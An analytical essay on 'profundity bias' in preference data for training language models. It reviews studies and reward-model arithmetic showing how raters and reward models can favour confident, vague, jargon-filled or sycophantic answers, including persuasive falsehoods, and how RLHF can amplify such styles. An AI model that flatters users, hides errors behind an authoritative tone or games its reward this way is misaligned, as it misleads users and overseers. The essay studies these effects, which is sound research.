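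In the two-by-two design, someone has to judge which answers are accurate. This is easy for an answer about the seasons but hard for the line about vitality and wholeness, because it contains nothing a specialist could mark false. A specialist who scores by counting errors would give a perfect score to a long response made of such sentences.

Counting errors favors responses that claim less. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write in a cautious, uncertain way, the responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, by the researchers' own check. They also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Vague responses of any length can likewise have fewer errors because they make fewer definite claims.

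One solution is to count checkable claims as well as errors. A claim is checkable if someone can name, before looking anything up, an observation that would show it to be false. "Exercise reduces visceral fat" is checkable because a trial could find no reduction. *Fool Me, Fool Me* sets a precedent for a third category by marking subjective statements separately from true and false ones.

Two people could independently restate each sentence of a response in plain words. If their restatements agree and are checkable, a specialist checks them without seeing the original wording, and so can't be swayed by its tone. If the restatements differ, or neither person can produce one, the sentence counts as uncheckable. Pennycook and colleagues observed that vagueness obscures whatever meaning a sentence is supposed to have. Disagreement between the restatements is one way to measure this vagueness.

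The choice of score then makes a large difference, as these invented counts for two responses illustrate:

| | Specific response | Deep-sounding response |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 1 |
| False claims | 1 | 0 |
| Uncheckable claims | 0 | 6 |
| True claims as a share of checkable claims | 89% | 100% |
| True claims as a share of all claims | 89% | 14% |

The deep-sounding response has fewer errors, and a higher share of its checkable claims are true. But it gives the user one piece of information, compared with eight in the other response. Reporting all three counts is safest, because any single percentage leaves out part of the comparison.

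Counting claims favours responses stuffed with trivial facts, so the counters should include only claims that bear on the question. It also treats a wrong date and a wrong dose as equal, though a specialist could give dangerous errors more weight. Some claims, such as "Exercise supports health", are checkable and true but nearly useless, like the astrology-book statements that Forer's students accepted. People will disagree about which claims are too useless to count, and researchers should report how often they did.

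The counts also show whether a matched pair is really matched. If the plain version makes five checkable claims and the profound version makes two, the versions differ in vagueness as well as tone. A preference for the profound version would still be worth knowing about, but we couldn't tell whether vagueness or tone caused it.

### Worse judgement or a lower bar

When people start to call more nonsense profound, they may have become worse at telling it apart from meaningful statements, or they may have become more willing to call anything profound. Psychologists can separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for studying uncertain judgements that distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, from response bias, which is a general lean towards one verdict.

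The theory assumes that every statement gives the reader some impression of depth. Meaningful sayings give a stronger impression on average than nonsense, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader answers "profound" whenever the impression passes her threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from each kind of statement follow a bell-shaped distribution, and both distributions have the same spread. The analysis then requires only two proportions: the hit rate, H, which is the share of meaningful sayings she calls profound, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of nonsense she calls profound.

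Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold, or criterion, is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell the two kinds apart, and a negative c means she leans towards "profound".

In a hypothetical study, researchers collect verdicts on both kinds of statement, then tell a second group that the statements came from admired thinkers. The table shows two ways the verdicts might change.

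| | Meaningful sayings called profound | Nonsense called profound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source given | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Admired source, first outcome | 90% | 75% | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| Admired source, second outcome | 80% | 75% | 0.17 | −0.76 |

Nonsense gains 15 points in both outcomes. In the first, d′ stays near 0.6 while the criterion moves from −0.55 to −0.98, so people still tell sense from nonsense as well as before but are using a lower threshold. In the second, they have largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. The gap between the two kinds of statement shrinks from 20 points to 15 in the first outcome because percentages bunch together as they approach 100, so simple subtraction would wrongly suggest that judgement had worsened.

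Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people may rate random sentences highly because they lean toward rating anything as profound, or because they are less sensitive to the difference between pseudo-profound and meaningful statements. They found some evidence for each explanation. In their third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high profundity ratings to mundane sentences and also rated the pseudo-profound statements higher than the other participants did, which suggests a general lean. To measure sensitivity, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating of pseudo-profound statements from their average rating of motivational quotations. Better reasoners tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.23, but in the fourth study the correlation was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

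Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding meaning in the clouds*, showed 201 people sequences of random coin tosses and asked how random or predetermined each seemed. Those who saw more order in the tosses gave higher ratings to pseudo-profound statements (a correlation of 0.35) and, more weakly, to motivational quotations (0.17). The gap between their average ratings for the two was also smaller. These people seem to have been both readier to give high ratings and less discerning, although a gap between average ratings has the same weakness as subtracting percentages.

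A low bar for calling statements profound affects preference labels less than ratings. A rater who finds everything profound finds both responses profound, so her generosity cancels out when she compares them. Under the theory's assumptions, a rater with a d′ of 0.59 who has to pick the deeper of two statements will pick the meaningful one over the nonsense about 66% of the time. With a d′ of 0.61, she will pick it about 67% of the time, even though her criterion has moved a long way. An average rating of 2.6 for random sentences could therefore come partly from a general tendency to rate statements as profound, which would never show in a choice between two responses.

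The same calculation works for the group that judges accuracy. A hit is now a true claim that the rater calls true, and a false alarm is a false claim that she calls true. Researchers can compute d′ and c separately for the plain and profound versions. If a deep tone lowers only the criterion, raters believe more claims, both true and false, and the effects in the choice model should roughly add. If it lowers d′, raters miss errors they would have caught in plain prose, which could produce the 42% in the earlier illustration.

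Studies of misinformation suggest that discrimination and response bias can change separately. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people in a hurry became worse at telling true items from false ones, but no more inclined to believe or disbelieve items overall. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test discriminated better, but showed no clear tendency towards belief or disbelief. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add a third influence, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Some test questions should therefore cover topics on which raters have no strong opinion, because raters may otherwise choose a grand sentence simply because they agree with it.

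### How training enlarges a lean

A 58% preference sounds harmless, since 42 raters in 100 still choose the plain version. But a trained model doesn't reproduce the raters' split. Developers train it to maximise its average reward, minus a penalty β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, called the reference. For an idealised model that can adopt any probabilities it likes, the solution is:

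policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here policy(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, reference(y) is that probability before training, and r(y) is the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives log policy(y) = log reference(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and then taking exponentials.

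Because the reward is divided by β, a small β magnifies small differences in reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, a model trained with β = 0.1 will give that response 99.9999% of the time, assuming the two were equally likely under the reference model.

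For the invented 58% preference, the reward gap is 0.32. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a profound-sounding response by exp(0.32/0.1), or about 25. If the starting model wrote this way in 10% of its responses, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 25 to 9, so the style appears in about 74% of responses, all else equal. A 55% preference would raise the share from 10% to about 45%.

The consequence is worse in the two-by-two illustration, where a deep tone added 0.78 points to an inaccurate answer's rating. If the model always gets a question wrong, training can't favour an accurate answer and can only change the tone of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, the share of those answers in the profound style would rise from 10% to more than 99%. If tone hides error, the model would sound most profound on the questions it knows least about.

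"All else equal" here means that profound and plain responses are otherwise equally good, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training continues until it reaches the ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues, who analyse sycophancy with the same formula, warn that limited data and imperfect optimisation could change the result in deployed systems. The result also depends on the reference model, because training cannot amplify a style that the reference model never uses.

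An average win rate can also hide differences between responses. Suppose ten deep-sounding answers to one prompt are each compared with the same plain answer. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins 1% of the time. Together they win 54% of the time, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly below zero. Shapira and colleagues show that under light training the average log-odds determine whether a style becomes more or less common, so the deep-sounding style would become a little rarer. Under heavy training the highest-scoring responses dominate, so the nine popular answers would make the style more common.

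Experiments on agreement support the idea that selecting responses by reward can amplify a bias in the reward. Researchers took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of responses, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it, and rarer on the others. The experiments did not test profundity, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that raises the reward.

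### How many choices a test needs

Since training can turn a 55% preference into something much larger, a good experiment should be able to detect one. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, which means that if the preference is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it. They also accept a 5% risk of reporting a preference when raters are in fact evenly split. The number of choices needed is then

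n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05²

which comes to about 780 independent choices. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.05 at the bottom is the difference between 55% and 50%. Because that difference is squared, larger preferences are much cheaper to find, and 58% needs only about 300 choices.

The test for hidden error needs more choices because it combines the uncertainty of three estimates. Researchers would need about 520 choices in each of the three pairings, or more than 1,500 in all, to show that the hypothetical 42% differs from the predicted 32%.

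These figures assume that the choices are independent, but they rarely are, because some raters like grand language and choose it repeatedly. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's choices. If each rater makes 20 choices and ρ is 0.1 (both invented numbers), the required sample rises from 780 choices to about 2,260. The number of questions matters too, because if all the raters see the same pair of answers, even a precise measure of their preference is almost no evidence about profundity in general.

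A rater's judgement can also drift during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's condition during the work systematically distort labels. Other answers may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one person who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Random answers move every result towards an even split. If one choice in five is random, a true 55% shrinks to 54%, and the experiment needs about 1,220 choices to distinguish that from an even split.

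Having several people rate each pair makes the result for that pair more reliable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), three or four raters per item gave moderate reliability, and about nine gave close to good reliability for text. But for estimating an average preference, spending on new questions and new raters usually helps more than paying for more ratings of the same pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices for 100 matched pairs on each surface feature they studied. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. With 100 pairs, the chance of detecting a preference is about 80% if the majority truly favours the feature in 65% of pairs, but less than 20% if the true figure is 55%.

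## Experiments that rewrite model responses and ask people to choose

Three teams have had language models write versions of a response and then asked people to score the versions or choose between them. The versions differed in how confident they sounded, how technical or vague their language was, or whether they agreed with a mistaken user. No team asked the models for a profound tone, so the results are relevant to profundity bias only to the extent that these features resemble a profound tone.

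### What an overall score captures

Hosking and colleagues started with 900 texts, some written by people and the rest by four chatbots. The texts were product descriptions, summaries of news articles and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic and getting facts wrong. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining how happy they would be with each text as a user.

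The researchers then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score, using a lasso regression, which sets weak effects to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misreporting information from the user's request lowered it much less.

The regression may understate how much raters care about truth. It relied on other crowdworkers to mark which texts contained errors, and they agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). When many marks are wrong, errors appear to lower scores less than they really do. The people giving overall scores may also have missed errors that would have bothered them. The regression can't distinguish raters who were indifferent to errors from raters who were unaware of them, but a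 reward model trained on such scores would learn little about accuracy in either case.

The crowdworkers who looked for errors also gave each text an overall score. Their scores followed the errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors, so looking for errors seems to have changed what the crowdworkers valued.

### Hidden instructions to sound confident

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the responses by adding an instruction, hidden from the raters, to the model's input. They told the model to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". In two other versions, they told it to use simple words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Including ordinary responses for comparison, they collected 1,500 outputs from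 five models.

Again, one group scored quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each response was, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. However, responses in simple language also seemed less assertive, so the two features were not fully separate.

A confident model might also make more mistakes, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the share of outputs that each group judged to contain a factual error. It excludes refusals, which made up 3.5% of ordinary responses and 24% of cautious ones.

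| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did, even though they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The rate at which they marked errors was about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary responses, less than a tenth in authoritative ones, and more than half in cautious ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the study's use of the most common answer among several raters, since an error that only one rater in four noticed would not be counted.

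The evidence that authoritative responses contained more errors is weak. If the 300 checked examples were spread evenly over the five instructions, each row of the table is based on about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. The crowdworkers' rates are based on more outputs, about 300 per instruction before refusals, and they fell from 7.1% to 2.2% as the tone went from cautious to authoritative. Unless the authoritative responses were much more accurate, which the researchers' checks don't suggest, the tone made them seem more accurate than they were.

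This looks like a halo effect, but the totals don't show whether the tone changed the raters' sensitivity to errors or only their response bias. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two groups' verdicts on each output.

The figures for repetition are in some ways more surprising, because readers can see repetition on the page, while checking a fact takes knowledge or research. The researchers found repetition in 5.1% of ordinary responses, 10.5% of authoritative ones and 15.2% of complex ones. The crowdworkers found it in 3.2%, 1.2% and 3.2%, respectively. These percentages also come from small samples, but they suggest that an impressive style can keep readers from noticing faults that take no expertise to find.

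Complexity had no clear effect on how the crowdworkers judged factual accuracy. They marked factual errors in 5.1% of simple responses and 4.4% of complex ones. If readers took long words as a sign of truth, we would expect a larger gap.

### Whether people liked the confident responses

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Both correlations are strong by the standards of this research, but they don't show how much either feature raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may regard a good response as more assertive. The wording of the question, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", makes this more likely, because good content can make a response persuasive.

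The hidden instructions give a better estimate of the causal effect, which is smaller. Asking the model to sound authoritative or complex raised quality scores only slightly. The cautious responses scored lowest, so raters seem to have disliked hesitation more than they liked extra confidence. That dislike may have been reasonable. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

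The study also compared Cohere models with Llama 2 13B Chat, an early Meta chatbot trained with RLHF. Llama 2's responses were more assertive than those of the Cohere models at the same quality score, and they changed more with the instructions. Llama 2 began its sloe gin recipe with "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink" under the authoritative instruction, but expressed concern about giving any recipe under the cautious one.

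Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is quite weak, since the models differed in many other ways and Cohere had also fine-tuned its own on preference scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose largest model came out best in the comparison.

The chatbots dated from 2023, so their error rates don't indicate how often current models make mistakes. The raters' habits are more likely to have lasted. Pseudo-profound statements are also worded confidently. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", for example, has no hedge such as "perhaps". If confident wording makes raters miss errors in a recipe, it could also make them miss errors in a grand sentence about health, but the experiment included no such sentences.

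### Rewriting a response twice

Hosking and colleagues had the models write a new response under each instruction, so a confident answer and a cautious one could make quite different claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues (ICLR 2026) rewrote existing responses instead, which produced more closely matched pairs. They studied five features: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

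The method used here comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring what reward models respond to. A language model rewrites a response to add jargon, then rewrites the jargon-filled version to remove the jargon, and raters compare the two rewrites. Comparing the jargon-filled version with the original would be simpler, but the model may also have changed other things, such as fixing awkward grammar or cutting a friendly opening. A rater who prefers the jargon-filled version may be reacting to those changes. When both versions are rewrites, such changes should affect both. This works only if the two rewrites have similar side effects.

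For every feature except vagueness, the three raters for each of the 100 pairs were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 300 per feature. They read a question and both responses, chose a response or declared a tie, and wrote a short justification.

Two formulas compare these choices with a model's. For pair i, let d be the score the reward model gives the version with more of the feature, minus the score it gives the other version. Let m be 1 if d is above zero and 0 if it isn't, and let h be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 if it didn't. Over N pairs:

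skew rate = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

miscalibration rate = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N

The model's skew rate is the average of m, which is how often the model chooses the version with more of the feature. The human skew rate is the average of h. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. If the model and the human majority each choose the version with more jargon in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skew rates are equal and the miscalibration rate is 100%.

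The team tested four reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows their average skew rates beside the human ones.

| Feature | Reward models | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below the human rate | about 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 11% or somewhat more (estimated) |

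Across the five features, the average correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. These averages combine features people liked with features they rejected. They also depend heavily on length, which had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices and +0.67 with reward models' choices.

The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time.

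### Why people rejected the jargon

The jargon result is the study's best evidence about ordinary raters, and it counts against the idea that they are swayed by impressive language. The study used questions from real chatbot users and compared responses rewritten with "advanced jargon" for a technical audience to responses rewritten in simple words that a non-expert could understand. Most raters preferred the jargon version in a reported 20.9% of the pairs that produced a clear majority, which fits 19 of 91. That is far below half, even allowing for the small sample.

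Individual raters agreed less than the majority votes suggest. The reported agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the 77.3% agreement for jargon means that 29 pairs were unanimous and 62 were split. If every dissenting vote went to the other version and not to a tie, between 30% and 44% of all individual votes were for jargon, depending on which pairs were unanimous. Training a reward model on single labels would therefore give it a much weaker signal against jargon than the 20.9% implies.

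People disliked jargon, but the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, which is close to an even split. If the models' choices had been unrelated to the human ones, the two would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed in more than 50%, so on this feature the reward models predicted the human majority no better than chance.

Detail may explain why this result differs from the 0.53 correlation between complexity and quality in Hosking and colleagues' data. In ordinary responses, complex language often comes with more detailed content, and raters may have been rewarding the detail. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon was supposed to add nothing, and raters could compare it with a plain version of the same answer. The results for length follow the same pattern. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer responses until repetition set in. When the rewriting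 model lengthened a response without being asked to add information, Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the longer version in only a third of pairs.

This suggests that people can recognise padding when they see the same answer without it, much as Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. Raters who produce preference labels usually have a harder task, because the two responses differ in content as well as style. Having to justify their choices in writing may also have helped these participants, since it is easier to defend a response as clear than as learned-sounding, and the team warned that it wouldn't accept careless work.

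People rejected jargon, but they might not reject a profound tone. Most readers know when they don't understand a term such as "adipocyte lipolysis", but they may not notice when a pleasant sentence about the body's forgotten wholeness has taught them nothing.

### Who judged the vague responses

Vagueness is closer to profundity than jargon is, and it showed the widest gap between people and reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues show the human rate for vagueness only in a chart, but their other figures give a rough estimate. The average gap between the models' skew rates and the human ones was 20.5 percentage points, so the five gaps total about 102. Length and jargon account for 53 points and lists for almost none, which leaves about 49 for vagueness and sycophancy together. If vagueness accounted for all 49, the human majority would have chosen the vague version in roughly 11% of pairs.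 Any gap for sycophancy, which seems to have been small, would raise that figure.

This is limited evidence that raters see through empty generalities, because the raters were three of the study's authors. The questions were about research on language processing, and crowdworkers often wouldn't have known enough to judge the answers. But the authors knew what they were testing, and someone who helped design the instructions for writing a vague response can probably recognise one easily. They agreed unanimously on 56 of the 98 pairs that had a clear majority, a much higher share than the crowdworkers did for jargon.

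They were also experts judging answers in their own field, like the specialists who weren't impressed by Eriksson's meaningless equation or Weisberg's irrelevant brain facts. We therefore can't infer from their judgments of vague answers about language processing how a crowdworker would judge vague answers about grief, diet or the purpose of life.

The choice of questions also made vagueness easier to reject. The team used 78 questions from an existing research dataset and generated 22 similar ones. They chose scientific questions because these call for detail, so a preference for a vague answer would be a clear flaw. This is a sensible way to find flaws in reward models, but it is much less informative about human raters, who are likely to find vagueness most appealing when a question has no obvious specific answer.

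The first rewriting instruction asked for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and seems "broad in scope rather than deep in explanation of any single point". The second asked the model to make the response precise again and, if there were several aspects, to explain the most relevant one in more depth. The raters therefore compared a shallow overview with a detailed answer on one point. If either version sounded deep, it was probably the detailed one.

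The two responses in the study's own example also differ in format. Both answer a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, but the specific one is in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one is a list with headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges". The reward models strongly favoured lists, so some of their 61% preference for vague responses may have been a preference for the format. With only 100 pairs, 61% is also barely distinguishable from an even split.

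The vague responses were formatted as lists, which the crowdworkers liked about as much as the reward models did. If the experts also liked lists, they rejected the vague responses despite the format, which makes their rejection of vagueness more convincing. The result is therefore good evidence that experts who are asked a technical question prefer a specific answer to a broad one. It is very weak evidence about other raters, other questions, or the effect of a deep tone.

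### Convincing answers that are wrong

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured which version people preferred but didn't vary whether it was true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would choose a well-written falsehood over a correct answer. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a health podcast and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and the researchers examined them. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked the chatbot to comment.

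The crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and one that agreed with the user and argued for the misconception as convincingly as possible. To find a persuasive version of the second, the researchers sampled 4,096 agreeing responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore tests what a very persuasive model could do, since few false answers in ordinary use would be selected this carefully.

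Five people without internet access judged each pair. They generally preferred the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, preferred the false answer to the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model preferred the false answer in 95% of all cases, which may partly reflect a preference for explanations.

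Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The hardest items may therefore include claims that are partly true, and people who chose the response that agreed with such a claim weren't necessarily fooled. The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

The raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the agreeing response flattered someone else. Raters who chose it may have shared the mistaken belief or been persuaded by the argument. The experiment tests only one pairing from the two-by-two design for separating accuracy from tone, a persuasive false answer against a helpful true one. Without a plainly written false answer, it can't show how much of the false answer's success came from its persuasive writing. It does show that ordinary raters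 who can't check a claim sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood, and profundity bias could do the most harm in the same way.

### Adapting the method to a profound tone

Researchers could fairly easily use double rewriting to test profundity itself. A language model could first rewrite an answer to sound wise and profound while keeping its claims and length, then rewrite the result in a plain tone, again keeping both. Crowdworkers would choose between the two versions on questions that include personal advice and technical subjects.

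The order of the rewrites affects what such a test can measure. The plain version is rewritten from the profound one, so both may lack facts that the first rewrite turned into metaphors. The pair is therefore a fair test of taste, since neither version contains more information than the other. But if a chatbot's profound answers usually contain less information than its plain ones, the test would understate the damage. To measure that damage, researchers would also have to compare the profound version with the original answer, and the rewriting model's other changes might affect the result.

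Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness pairs have the opposite problem. Their second instruction was to make the vague text precise, but that text no longer contained the necessary details, so the rewriting model had to supply its own. Some of these may have been wrong, and the study did not report how accurate each version was.

A separate group should rate how profound, confident and complex each version sounds, as Hosking and colleagues' third group did for assertiveness and complexity. An instruction to sound profound would probably change all three, and including these ratings in the choice model could show how profundity affects people's choices after accounting for confidence and complexity.

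## What existing preference datasets show

Rewriting experiments use about a hundred pairs of responses per feature. Published preference datasets contain thousands or even hundreds of thousands of pairs, and developers have trained models on many of these datasets. If profundity bias influences training, the preference labels should contain some trace of it. But nobody controlled how the responses in each pair differ, so researchers have to look for patterns afterwards.

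### Counting the pairs that differ

The simplest method is to pick a feature, find the pairs in which only one response has it, and count how often that response was chosen. Pairs in which both responses have the feature, or neither does, can't be used to measure its effect. For example, if both responses contain a list in 500 of 1,000 pairs and neither does in 300, only 200 pairs are useful. If the response with the list was chosen in 130 of those, responses with lists have a win rate of 65%.

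Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, which was used to train the four reward models they studied. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Distinguishing that small lead from an even split would take about 500 pairs in which only one response contained jargon.

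The paper's text gives no such percentage for vagueness, but it reports that the correlation between vagueness and being chosen was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where the expert raters mostly rejected the vague version. The labels therefore don't seem to have rewarded vagueness directly, which fits the suspicion that the list format partly drove the reward models' choices.

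GPT-4o judged which responses were structured, vague or full of jargon. Its instructions didn't define jargon or vagueness, and they revealed which response had won by labelling the two texts "Chosen Response" and "Rejected Response". This may have biased GPT-4o towards finding faults such as vagueness in the rejected response, a risk that hiding the outcome would have removed.

### Who chose the responses in Skywork

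Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but people's ratings produced less than a tenth of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the pairs came from:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
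| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about harmful requests |

Liu and colleagues also name humans as the annotators of WildGuardMix, but nobody compared two responses in that dataset. The team made a refusal the chosen response and an answer the rejected one for harmful requests, and did the reverse for harmless requests. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly.

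The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested used a slightly smaller version of the collection, with about 77,000 pairs. If their 2,500 pairs were a random sample of it, only about 235 came from people's ratings. Even for those pairs, people scored each response for helpfulness, and the response with the higher score was labeled "chosen".

The 65.5% and 54.4% figures are therefore mostly evidence about ArmoRM. Its scores are questionable because it often rated responses from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. Liu and colleagues suspected a rating bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores when they selected pairs.

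This also changes how we should read the jargon result. In the rewritten pairs, the human majority chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features stand out more in these pairs because little else differs. That may contribute, but the simpler explanation is that most of the training labels did not come from people.

The other sources can also produce misleading patterns. Refusals rarely contain lists or technical terms, so under the WildGuardMix rule, responses with these features tend to win when the request is harmless and lose when it is harmful. OffsetBias includes rejected responses designed to look well-formed but contain errors, which would weaken any link between polish and winning.

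The Magpie pairs also mostly involve questions where we would not expect profundity to raise ratings. Half are mathematics problems and another 14% concern programming. Requests for advice make up 7.6% and creative writing 1.3%. A numbered list in a mathematics answer may be a worked solution.

### Weighing many features at once

A count for one feature can pick up the effect of another. If responses with jargon also tend to be longer, a preference for length will look like a preference for jargon. Regression deals with this by estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, but it can only hold fixed the features that someone has measured.

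*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put their own questions to two chatbots and pick the better response. The researchers dropped ties and longer conversations, then sampled 5,240 pairs of responses covering ten kinds of task and a group of unsafe requests.

GPT-4-Turbo rated most responses from 0 to 3 on properties such as friendliness, clarity and richness of information, and listed their errors. Length came from a word count. For each of 29 properties, a pair then received +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. The model that predicts the vote is

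P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

where each φ is one of those comparisons and each α is the weight of that property. If two responses differ in a single property, the one with more of it wins with probability σ(α).

In one pair, a user asked for a plan for a day in Paris with no museums and preferably vegan food. The first response was 102 words long. The second was 346 words long, included a museum and recommended a "vegan bakery" that isn't vegan. The user chose the first response, which scored +1 for clarity and for having fewer severe errors, −1 for length and for richness of information, and 0 for authoritative tone.

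Li and colleagues concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are. The table shows how often a response with fewer errors would win if everything else were equal, averaged across task types.

| Response has fewer | Website users | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
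| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo is the only model that scored far above the users, but it also marked the errors. An error it missed couldn't affect its own choice, while a user who noticed that error would seem to be choosing for some other reason. Four of the researchers checked 50 of the pairs and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors GPT-4-Turbo had listed. That is fairly good, but the remaining mistakes would make users look more careless than they were. The comparison is therefore unfair to the users, though their own figures still suggest that they often overlooked or forgave moderate errors.

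Users also disliked responses that admitted limits. This was among their three least favoured properties in nine of the eleven groups, and the dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation. The definition covers statements such as "I cannot do something", which users may dislike because they come in place of an answer. The study did not separately measure careful wording such as "the evidence is mixed", so the result does not necessarily show a preference for confident wisdom.

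Several properties are closer to a deep tone. One is an authoritative tone, which the researchers defined as sounding confident and expert even if the response isn't fully correct. It ranked second among users' preferences for practical writing, such as emails and reports, and third for exam questions. Figures of speech, including metaphor and personification, ranked in the bottom three for practical writing. For advice, users' top three preferences were rich information, length and good formatting.

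These rankings give little support to the idea that users generally reward lofty language, but they couldn't have revealed much of such a preference. The average rating for figures of speech was 0.16 out of 3, so hardly any responses were metaphorical. None of the 29 properties measured vagueness or profundity. A response about the body's forgotten wholeness would have scored high for figures of speech and low for information, and the regression would have treated those as separate, additive effects.

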